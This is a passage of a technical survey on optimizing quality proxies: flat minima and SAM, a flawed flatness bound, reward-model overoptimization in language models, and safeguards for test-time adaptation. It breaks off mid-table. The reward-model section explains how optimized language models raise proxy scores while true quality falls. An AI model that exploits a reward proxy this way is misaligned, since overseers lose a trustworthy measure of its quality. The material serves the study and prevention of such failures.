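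The amount of training data can have a similar effect. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that minima reached by training on large datasets look sharp when measured on smaller datasets, but generalize better than any of the flat minima in its experiments.

### Training for flatness

SAM, or sharpness-aware minimization, makes flatness part of the training objective. Standard training looks for parameters with a low loss, while SAM looks for parameters whose worst neighbour within a radius ρ also has a low loss. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, approximate this with three steps for each batch of labelled images:

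1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current parameters.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and compute the gradient there.
3. Return to the original parameters and update them with the second gradient.

SAM needs two gradients per update, so Foret and colleagues let standard training run for up to twice as many passes through the data. SAM still did better in nearly every comparison. It lowered the error of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%, and that of another network on CIFAR-100 from 14.6% to 11.6%. The gains were largest when some training labels were wrong. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were random, test accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 93.4% with SAM.

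These tests used data from the same distribution as the training data. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) adapted the search for flatness to domain generalization, in which a model learns from several labelled domains and must work on one it has never seen. The method averages a network's parameters over many steps of a single training run. The averaging starts when the loss on held-out images from the training domains first stops falling, and ends when that loss has clearly begun to rise. The averaged parameters tend to lie near the middle of a flat region, rather than near its edge, where standard training tends to stop.

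The next table shows accuracy on unseen domains. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and TerraInc contains images from wildlife cameras.

| Training | PACS | TerraInc | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.5% | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| SAM | 85.8% | 43.3% | 64.5% |
| Standard with SWAD | 88.1% | 50.0% | 66.9% |
| SAM with SWAD | 87.1% | 45.3% | 65.5% |

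SWAD raised average accuracy by 3.6 points. Some of this gain came from longer training, because Cha and colleagues tripled the number of steps on the largest benchmark. Standard training averaged 64.2% when they reran it with the extra steps, which reduces SWAD's gain to 2.7 points. That is still larger than the gain from any other method in their comparison.

SWAD's averaging also smooths out fluctuations in accuracy between training steps, so the choice of checkpoint matters less. Under standard training, these fluctuations were so large that the result depended heavily on which checkpoint was kept. When Cha and colleagues instead chose the start and end of the averaging period to maximize accuracy on the held-out source images, accuracy on the unseen domains fell slightly, from 83.0% to 82.4% on two benchmarks. They attribute the drop to overfitting the held-out images.

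### Does flatness explain the gains?

Cha and colleagues support SWAD with a theorem that bounds the error on the target domain by the sum of three terms: the worst source loss within a small radius, a measure of the distance between the domains, and a term that depends on the number of training examples. Seeking flat minima can lower only the first. If the domains are far apart, the second can be large however flat the minimum is.

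In the same experiments, SAM, which optimizes flatness directly, helped much less than SWAD on unseen domains and lowered accuracy on TerraInc. Adding SAM to SWAD also made SWAD worse on average. SWAD found flatter minima than SAM, which could explain why SAM helped less, but not why adding it made SWAD worse. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the parameters that SWAD averages too similar to one another.

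Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, build a different explanation on this idea of diversity. Averaging the parameters of M similar networks gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the networks' outputs. The expected squared error of the average is then approximately

bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M.

Bias is the error that the networks share on average, variance is how much a single network's prediction varies between training runs, and covariance is how much two networks' predictions vary together. If the variance is 4, averaging 20 networks reduces the sum of the last two terms from 4 to 3.05 when the covariance is 3, and to 1.15 when the covariance is 1. More diverse networks therefore gain more from averaging, and flatness doesn't appear in the formula.

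To increase diversity, Ramé and colleagues averaged networks from separate training runs that started from the same pretrained weights but used different hyperparameters. This improved on the best previous results for the same kind of benchmark. The formula also predicts that averaging won't help when a spurious correlation reverses in the target domain, because all the networks make the same mistake. Ramé and colleagues saw this on coloured digits whose colours had matched the labels in training. However, these comparisons don't vary flatness while holding diversity fixed, so flatness may still contribute to SWAD's gains.

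It is also uncertain why SAM works, because studies disagree about whether it makes minima flatter. Foret and colleagues found that SAM lowered the largest curvature of one network from about 24 to 1, but Dinh and colleagues showed that this kind of measure can change while the predictions stay the same. Using measures that rescaling doesn't affect, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM often made minima sharper, as in the CIFAR-10 table. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of small images, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while two sharpness measures fell slightly. So accuracy improved whether these measures rose or fell.

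Both findings about SAM can be true, because SAM protects a network against the worst change to its parameters within a small radius, and that doesn't guarantee low sharpness by other definitions. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) adds that SAM's final parameters can lie near a steep side of an otherwise good region. Averaging the parameters from a SAM run moved them to a flatter place, and for one network this worked better than either SAM or averaging alone. The opposite happened on Cha and colleagues' unseen domains, and Ramé and colleagues see the contrast as further evidence that flatness doesn't explain success under distribution shift.

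### Training on an upper bound

Relative flatness takes a lot of computation, so *FAM* (Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues, 2023) adds it to the training loss for only one layer. The paper reports better accuracy on several image datasets. It also describes an approximation that takes less computation, the sum of the layer's squared weights times the trace of its Hessian.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows what can go wrong with this approximation. For the final layer of a classifier and a single image, it is

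B = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²).

W contains a row of weights for each class, h is the image's features, p is the predicted probabilities, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. B is an upper bound on relative flatness. But adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged while B can grow without limit.

Suppose there are three classes and a single feature equal to 1, so each class has one weight.

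| Weights | Predicted probabilities | Relative flatness | Upper bound B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| (0, −1, −2) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.42 | 2.45 |
| (11, 10, 9) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.42 | 148 |

The second row sets one class's weights to zero, a common convention in statistics. Opazo proves that this convention doubles B on average over the choice of class, compared with weights that average zero. In the example, it multiplies B by 2.5, 1 or 2.5, depending on which class's weights are set to zero.

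Training on B makes the problem worse. By the product rule, the gradient of B has one part that changes the size of the weights and another that changes the model's confidence. The second part is multiplied by ‖W‖², so training pushes much harder on the same predictor's confidence if its weights contain a large common shift. Weakening the penalty doesn't solve this in general, because it shrinks both parts of the gradient.

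Opazo tested this on 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair made the same predictions, but a shift had made B a hundred times larger for one of them. After a single training step with B in the objective, the predictions no longer matched in any pair. In all five pairs of fully trained image classifiers, at least one predicted probability differed by 0.99 or more between the two networks.

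Subtracting the average row of the weights from every row before computing B fixes this. This centring changes no predictions and gives the smallest B that shifting every row by the same vector can produce, so the result is still a valid upper bound. With centred weights, the values of B in each pair matched to within rounding error.

This repair corrects for only one way of rewriting a network, and the centred bound can still be very loose. On networks trained to do modular addition, it was more than 100 times the relative flatness. The hundredfold shifts were produced deliberately, and the original problem is usually small in practice. In five ordinary image classifiers, B started only 10% to 12% above its centred value, and weight decay reduced the excess during training.

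Opazo also examined experiments that test whether flatness is necessary for generalization by training a network to raise B and checking whether it still generalizes. On CIFAR-10, this training lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and accuracy recovered once the network was no longer trained to raise B. The result shows that raising B can do harm, but it doesn't establish that flatness is necessary, because B can rise without any change in relative flatness. Runs with the centred score were also inconclusive.

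A valid bound on curvature can also fail as a measure of robustness. Where the average loss is at a minimum, its slope is zero, but the slopes of the loss on individual images usually are not. Opazo constructed a classifier for which a 1% change in one input raised the loss by more than 210 times what a published formula based on B allowed. The formula had left out the slope. This is also a problem for the original geometric argument, because under a distribution shift the loss on each image depends on its slope as well as its curvature.

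### Choosing the flattest model

Selection by flatness could work if the flattest models in a pool were accurate, even if some sharp ones were too. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested this weaker claim and found no consistent support in any of their pools. By one measure, the flattest ImageNet transformers tended to have the highest error.

Results from Mason-Williams and colleagues show what such a search would select. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven values of SAM's radius, where zero means standard training. The Fisher–Rao norm is another sharpness measure that rescaling the layers doesn't affect.

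| SAM radius | Fisher–Rao norm | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 72.0% | 58.6% |
| 0.0025 | 0.02 | 73.3% | 60.1% |
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 74.2% | 61.0% |
| 0.025 | 0.07 | 77.4% | 64.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 79.4% | 66.3% |
| 0.25 | 8.7 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 62.9% | 52.8% |

A developer who chose the flattest setting would get 60.1% accuracy on corrupted images, 8.4 points below the best. Choosing the sharpest would be even worse. In the earlier table, the flattest model is the one without regularization, and it is 12.8 points less accurate on corrupted images than the best.

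Flatness might work better for selecting among models that differ in fewer ways. Among the ResNets that Andriushchenko and colleagues trained with the same image alterations, which differed mainly in learning rate and SAM radius, flatter models had lower test error. But the seven settings above, which differ only in SAM radius, show nearly the opposite pattern, so this result may depend on the training setup or the sharpness measure. The large validator benchmarks described earlier did not include a flatness score, so these small pools are the closest available test.

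Selecting models by flatness also requires labelled source data, and a developer who has that data can hold some back and select by source accuracy instead. In both CIFAR-10 tables, the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary test images also had the highest accuracy on corrupted ones.

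## Comparison with reward-model overoptimization

A reward model is a learned substitute for human judgment. When developers train a language model too hard on one, the language model's quality rises and then falls while its reward score keeps rising, much as with majority voting. Researchers have fitted simple formulas to this curve for reward models, but apparently not for any label-free proxy. The early part of the curve probably applies to label-free proxies too, because a similar formula follows from the mathematics of majority voting. The later part may not, because label-free training can collapse suddenly and adds no new labels to correct the proxy.

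### How researchers measure overoptimization

To build a reward model, developers ask people which of two responses to the same prompt is better, then train a model to give the preferred response a higher score. They use that score as the reward when training a language model. Tracking true quality during this training would take a very large number of human judgments.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people:

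1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of prompts, and the gold model, with 6 billion parameters, marked the better response in each pair.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. They optimized the language model's responses against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning.
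4. They recorded the proxy score and the gold score as optimization increased.

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One of the prompts was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten responses, the one kept was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it was a response about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a response about potholes, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Results for single prompts vary this much, so the fitted curves describe averages over many prompts.

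### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. If the original model's average gold score is set to zero, Gao and colleagues' formulas for the gold score R are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the optimization method and the reward model. A larger a means a faster early gain, and a larger b means an earlier peak.

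For best-of-n, the derivative of R with respect to d is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), with a value of a²/(4b). The score returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative of the gold score is a − b − b ln d. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b e^(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

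The table uses invented constants: a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. KL divergence is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 5 | – | 1.39 |
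| 54.6 | 7.39 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.39 |

The dashes mark distances that best-of-n can't reach in practice, since 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They tested the best-of-n formula more strictly, choosing it using data up to n = 1,000 and then finding that it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

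They also link the constants to variants of Goodhart's law. If the proxy's only flaw were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would never fall, as in the earlier selection example without collapsed models. The gap between a and the slope of the proxy score can therefore represent regressional Goodhart. They attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when optimization produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

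### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive this, let u be a response's position when all possible responses are ranked by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single random response, u is uniform, with density 1. For the best of n, u has density n u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n u^(n−1)) under that second density. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

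| n | KL divergence | d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues did this work, reports that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before true quality began to fall.

The formula assumes that no two sampled responses get the same score. Suppose a model gives one of only two answers, each half the time. A model that always gives the higher-scoring answer diverges from the original by ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so best-of-n sampling can't exceed that however large n is, but the formula gives 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples where the exact divergence levels off like this, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the formula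 as an upper bound.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both in improving the gold score and in overoptimizing. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. A model can also diverge greatly in ways that affect neither score, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

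### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both *a* and *b* changed smoothly with the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of *a* fit all sizes, while *b* fell as size increased, so larger reward models could be optimized further before the gold score began to fall.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, the reward models were barely better than chance at predicting which response the gold model preferred. Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. Training four times on the same 2,000 lowered the reward model's error on held-out comparisons only from 0.686 to 0.684 (chance is 0.693), while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

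The size of the language model being optimized mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than one with 1 billion under direct alignment, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model.

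In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without improving the gold score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), however, states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be sensitive to the training settings, so the question is open.

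### What the 2026 revision adds

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain the early part of the curve and add a rule for the amount of data. They assume that the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence, the average gain in quality is then at most

K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The gain can therefore grow no faster than d, which matches the early rise in both of Gao and colleagues' formulas.

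The arithmetic is nearly the same as in the earlier selection example. The largest of 100 normal values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound for n = 100 is √(2 × 3.62) = 2.69. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to earlier work on selection bias in data analysis.

The gain also can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller bound applies, so they recommend increasing K with ln(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of optimization.

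They tested the rule for data by training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached during optimization. With the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all ten settings, √(ln M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation, though ln M fitted slightly better in two settings with noisy preferences. The results rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but they distinguish √(ln M) from ln M only for the larger proxies trained on noiseless preferences.

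This result fills a gap left by Gao and colleagues, who varied the amount of data but found no clean rule. It doesn't replace their formulas for the decline, because Aouad and colleagues fitted only the peaks. They also selected or reweighted existing responses from a fixed model instead of training a language model against the proxies.

### Where the parallel holds

Under majority-vote training, accuracy also rises at first and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Two studies found something similar when they only used a label-free score to select from a language model's outputs, without training the model.

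Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 people to rate short passages written by GPT-2, an early language model. Ratings rose with the probability that the model assigned to a passage, up to a log-probability of about −58, and then fell. The most probable passages often just repeated the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of samples lay beyond the turning point, but the chance that at least one of N samples does is at most 1 − 0.995^N, which is 5% for ten samples and 39% for a hundred. A search for the most probable passage would therefore find these failures far more often than ordinary sampling does.

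*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) used several confidence scores to choose among up to 64 solutions to each maths problem. With most of the scores, accuracy stopped improving or fell beyond 16 solutions (1.8 nats), but with self-certainty it kept improving up to 64. This may be partly because the other scores tended to favour longer solutions, while self-certainty did not.

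The way they combined the scores also mattered. On another set of problems, they averaged the self-certainty of all solutions that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest average. Accuracy fell from 46.9% with eight solutions to 32.9% with 64, while the accuracy of majority voting rose from 58.6% to 63.4%. An average ignores how many solutions support an answer, so a rare answer can be chosen because of one solution with high self-certainty, and larger samples contain more rare answers.

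Self-certainty remained useful for selection in these tests but failed as a training reward in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. A proxy that works for selecting among 64 outputs may therefore still fail when training can change the model that produces them.

### New labels can correct a reward model

Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the responses that the current model writes and fit the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and refits the reward model before each one, the gold score becomes

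R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

The gain over a single stage is b d ln k. With the invented constants above, at d = 7.39, two stages would add 1.0 to the gold score and four would add 2.0. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so each extra stage adds less. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same across stages and that the stages' distances add up to d. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimization, with diminishing gains per round.

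A reward model can be retrained on new human preference labels, but label-free proxies have no equivalent correction. More unlabelled images make an entropy score more precise without making confidence a better sign of accuracy. A majority vote changes as the model changes, but it contains no outside information about which answers are right.

With no comparisons, M is zero and the data bound limits the gain to σ√(2 ln 1) = 0. Aouad and colleagues assume that comparisons are the only source of information about quality. Label-free proxies can still produce gains because they use a different source, such as the tendency of confident answers to be correct, but they can lose their value when that tendency disappears.

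### The worst outcome is known in advance

Nobody knows beforehand which response a reward model will score highest. For example, nothing in the training method suggests that the answer to a riddle about a sponge will involve a tornado. For entropy and majority voting, however, it follows directly from the formula that giving the same confident answer to every question is one harmful optimum.

This optimum is also a finite distance away. OpenAI points out that if a developer keeps sampling until a response falls in some chosen set, the resulting distribution's KL divergence from the original model is −ln of the set's original probability. A model that answers "1" to a problem 1% of the time is therefore ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from always answering "1". If it solves the problem 20% of the time, it is ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats from always solving it.

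By this measure, the right answer is closer than the useless answer. Training can still reach the useless answer first, because one change to the shared parameters can produce it on every problem at once. A weak KL penalty makes little difference. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty for a distance of 4.6 nats is less than 0.005, while the majority-vote reward can be as high as 1.

Gao and colleagues' formulas also can't fully describe such a collapse. In both, the gold score can fall without limit, but accuracy stops falling at zero, or at the share of problems for which the constant answer is right.

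### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

The decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments was smooth enough to fit with two constants. Label-free training can fail more abruptly, as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment on the DAPO problems, although He and colleagues also saw slow declines.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for sudden collapse on large training sets. In a simplified model of majority-vote training, each of N problems has two possible answers and a logit

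z = u + λv.

Each problem has its own u, but all problems share v, which represents a general preference for one answer. The constant λ sets how strongly v affects each problem. Each u receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives all of it.

Two processes then compete. On each problem, probability gradually concentrates on the answer that is already most likely. Meanwhile, any small push on v grows, but only while enough problems are undecided, which here means that the most likely answer has a probability below 79%. With more problems, the concentration happens more slowly on each one, so the push has more time to grow. If it grows large enough, every problem ends up with the same answer.

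Ding's formula for the critical number of problems is

N = 2.6/(λ² ln(0.096/F)), where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Here p is the initial probability of the favoured answer, and the constant 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and p = 62%, the formula gives a threshold of about 510 problems, and the simulations gave 536. With p = 73%, the formula gives about 4,500. The chance of collapse went from 0 to 1 as N changed by a factor of a few around the threshold.

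Ding also trained small neural networks to compare sums of digits. Removing the common direction from a network prevented collapse in every run, and adding it back caused collapse. But forecasts based on the network before training were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. The theory identifies a plausible cause of collapse but doesn't give a reliable safety limit for real networks.

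### Finished models have no natural starting point

Best-of-n sampling has an obvious reference distribution, the original model's responses, but a hospital choosing among fifty finished classifiers has none. A developer could use a uniformly random choice among the N candidates as the reference, which would put each candidate ln N nats away. But this distance depends on which candidates the developer included, and it is a poor guide to the likely harm.

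In Cygert and colleagues' results for Tent, choosing the setting with the lowest entropy was disastrous with small batches and almost harmless with large ones. The KL divergence from a random choice was the same in both cases, ln 8 = 2.1 nats, because there were always eight settings to choose from.

A developer can calculate the average KL divergence between a classifier's predictions before and after training. This distance has a clear meaning, but it also grows when the classifier becomes more confident without changing any answers, so two classifiers could be equally far from their starting points after very different changes in accuracy.

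### Has anyone fitted such a curve to a label-free proxy?

No study appears to have fitted a formula relating true accuracy to KL divergence for a language model trained or selected on a label-free proxy. Shafayat and colleagues plotted both quantities during training but did not fit a formula to them.

The sharpening theorem implies a curve for a single problem. If the majority answer's probability rises slightly from p to q and nothing else about the solutions changes, the KL divergence is approximately (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so q − p is proportional to d, the square root of the divergence. The gold score rises in the same way early in Gao and colleagues' curves. By the exact KL formula, a majority answer that starts at 40% reaches 62% at 0.10 nats and 100% at 0.92 nats. Accuracy rises with it only if that answer is right. The curve does not fall later, because the theorem leaves out the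 effect of one problem on another.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, include that effect but predict a different quantity, namely which answer majority-vote training will settle on for each multiple-choice question. Their forecast uses the model's initial probabilities and a measurement of how an update to one answer changes the others, with no constants fitted to the results. When they trained on 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, against a forecast of 67%. When they trained on each question separately, it won 83% of the time. The answers were single letters and the training had no KL penalty, so the method may not extend to long solutions.

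Fitting an accuracy curve should be easier than Gao and colleagues' original experiment because the benchmarks for studying label-free proxies already include correct answers. Researchers could measure true accuracy at each distance without a gold model.

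## Ways to keep a proxy useful while optimizing it

Most remedies for proxy failure prevent only one way of improving the proxy without improving accuracy, such as giving every image the same label. In tests on corrupted images, the best remedies raise average accuracy by about 15 to 25 percentage points over the unadapted model. But nearly all of them have settings, and choosing these by a label-free score can cause the same failure. Labeling a few target images is still the most reliable protection, and there are efficient ways to choose which ones.

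### Rewarding varied predictions

Information maximization (InfoMax), one of the validators described earlier, adds a reward for variety to entropy minimization and can also serve as a training objective. For n images with predictions p₁ to pₙ and average prediction p̄, the score is

InfoMax = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ),

where H is the entropy. The table compares two models that sort photographs into deer and foxes.

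| Model | Predictions | Average entropy | Entropy of the average prediction | InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | (0.9, 0.1) for half the photographs, (0.1, 0.9) for the rest | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Collapsed | (0.99, 0.01) for every photograph | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Average entropy alone favours the collapsed model, while InfoMax favours the healthy one.

The earlier example with three photographs and a shared bias shows how this works during training. At a bias of zero, entropy minimization pushes the bias up by 0.276, but the variety term pushes it down by 0.290. At a bias of 1, the pushes are 0.537 up and 0.602 down. The downward push is larger in both cases, so the bias falls and the classifier continues to call the third photograph a fox. If that photograph shows a deer at an odd angle, the variety term preserves a mistake that entropy minimization alone would have corrected.

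The same problem affects selection when the true classes are unbalanced. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia. A perfect classifier that is certain of every diagnosis has an InfoMax score of 0.199. A classifier that diagnoses pneumonia in half the patients, with 90% confidence in every prediction, scores 0.368 but is at most 55% accurate. A developer could instead compare the average prediction with the true prevalence of pneumonia, but would have to learn that prevalence from a source other than the images.

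InfoMax can also choose poorly when the classes are balanced. In *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows*, Ito, Tanji and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on measurements of simulated quantum systems, with equal numbers of examples per class. They tried 405 combinations of settings and chose among the resulting models with InfoMax or EnsV, which selects the model whose predictions are closest to the candidates' average. They evaluated the chosen models by macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that is lowered by missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

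On four versions of a task about chains of interacting spins, EnsV had a higher median macro-F1 than InfoMax, at 0.81 to 0.86 against 0.72 to 0.76. InfoMax did better on two tasks about quantum error-correcting codes, with 0.88 and 0.89 against 0.84 and 0.83 for EnsV. InfoMax scores each model in isolation, and Ito and colleagues suggest that comparing candidates helps when their quality varies widely.

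Adding a reward for varied predictions to the training objective doesn't guarantee stability either. In their *RDumb* experiments, Press and colleagues tested SLR, which encourages a model to use all classes equally and keeps its final layer fixed. Its accuracy averaged 11.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 20.5% for the unadapted model. They didn't test the variety term separately, so the cause of the failure is unclear. In their 2023 study of domain adaptation, Chen, Gao and colleagues found that InfoMax becomes a poor guide for choosing training settings once training maximizes it.

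### Restoring the original parameters

A second group of remedies limits how far a model can move from its starting point. RDumb restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Between resets, it trains with the loss from an earlier method, ETA. This loss is a weighted entropy that skips uncertain images and images whose predictions resemble the average of previous predictions.

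The next table compares RDumb with other ways to limit movement. The short test has 750,000 images and the long one 7.5 million.

| Method | Limit on movement | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | – | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| ETA | none | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | ETA's loss plus a penalty for leaving the original parameters | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| CoTTA | restores 0.1% of the parameters at every step | 34.0% | 7.7% |
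| RDumb | ETA's loss, restoring all parameters every 1,000 steps | 46.5% | 38.9% |

RDumb differs from ETA only in its resets, which raised accuracy on the long test from 1.1% to 38.9%. A developer who ran only the short test, where ETA looked safe, would have missed the collapse. EATA's penalty, which resembles the KL penalties used with language models, also prevented most of the damage, but it slowed adaptation. With a vision transformer on the long test, EATA reached 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, and Press and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty didn't help.

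A reset does little harm because ETA adapts quickly. But resetting leaves the objective unchanged, so a model can still fail between resets. On the hardest stream, one of nine networks ended with 8.0% accuracy under RDumb, compared with 9.3% without adaptation.

Someone must also choose the reset interval. Press and colleagues did so using labelled images with four types of corruption that did not appear in the short test. Accuracy on these images was 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000, so it hardly depended on the exact interval once that was long enough. Entropy keeps falling after accuracy has peaked, so choosing the interval with the lowest entropy would probably favour very long intervals and undo the protection that resets provide.

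### Filtering images and detecting collapse

SAR combines a reset with two other safeguards. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, developed it after studying how Tent collapses. They found that the gradient suddenly grew as the model began to collapse, then shrank almost to zero. SAR therefore changes entropy minimization in three ways:

1. **Filter.** It skips images whose entropy exceeds 2.76, which is 40% of the maximum for 1,000 classes. This removes some of the images that produce large gradients.
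2. **Sharpness-aware step.** It lowers the entropy at the worst nearby point in parameter space, as SAM does for a labelled loss. The remaining large gradients should then do less damage.
3. **Reset trigger.** It restores the original parameters when a running average of the entropy falls below a threshold.

The third part treats very low entropy as a warning of collapse, even though lowering entropy is the aim of the training.

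Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested them on severely corrupted images that arrived sorted by class.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Entropy minimization | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| With the filter | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With the filter and sharpness-aware step | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| With all three parts | 37.0% | 58.2% |

The trigger's entire gain came from two corruptions. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost.

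Both networks use layers that normalize each image separately, so a batch containing only deer cannot distort the means and standard deviations. On a ResNet-50 that used ordinary batch normalization instead, Tent lowered accuracy on sorted images from 18.0% to 2.1%.

In the main comparison, SAR still lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 7.1% on elastic distortion, which warps the image, and from 40.4% to 23.9% on snow. In the test of SAR's separate parts, the reset trigger made no difference on elastic distortion, so a model can apparently lose much of its accuracy before its entropy falls low enough to cause a reset.

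Tuning can also make the safeguards ineffective. In Cygert and colleagues' experiments, choosing SAR's settings by the lowest entropy gave much lower accuracy than the median setting. The safeguards limited the damage at typical settings but were too weak at the settings chosen this way.

### Making the collapsed solution harder to reach

ZeroSiam, the 2025 method from Chen and colleagues, changes the training objective. It inserts a small linear layer, the predictor, before the final classifier. The model then makes two predictions from the same features, one through the predictor (p) and one without it (q). The loss is

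H(p) + KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the first prediction and the KL terms measure how far the two predictions differ. Training treats q as a fixed target when it computes the gradient.

The predictor starts out making no change, so p and q are identical. During training it quickly learns simple ways to lower the entropy, such as favouring one class. These changes make p differ from q, and the KL terms then counteract them. Chen and colleagues found that the predictor moved further from its starting point when the images arrived in a more unbalanced order, which fits this explanation.

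The next table shows average accuracy over five networks on severely corrupted images. The last row shows results from the test described earlier, in which the methods adapted only to images the original model had misclassified.

| Images used for adaptation | Unadapted | Tent | SAR | EATA | ZeroSiam |
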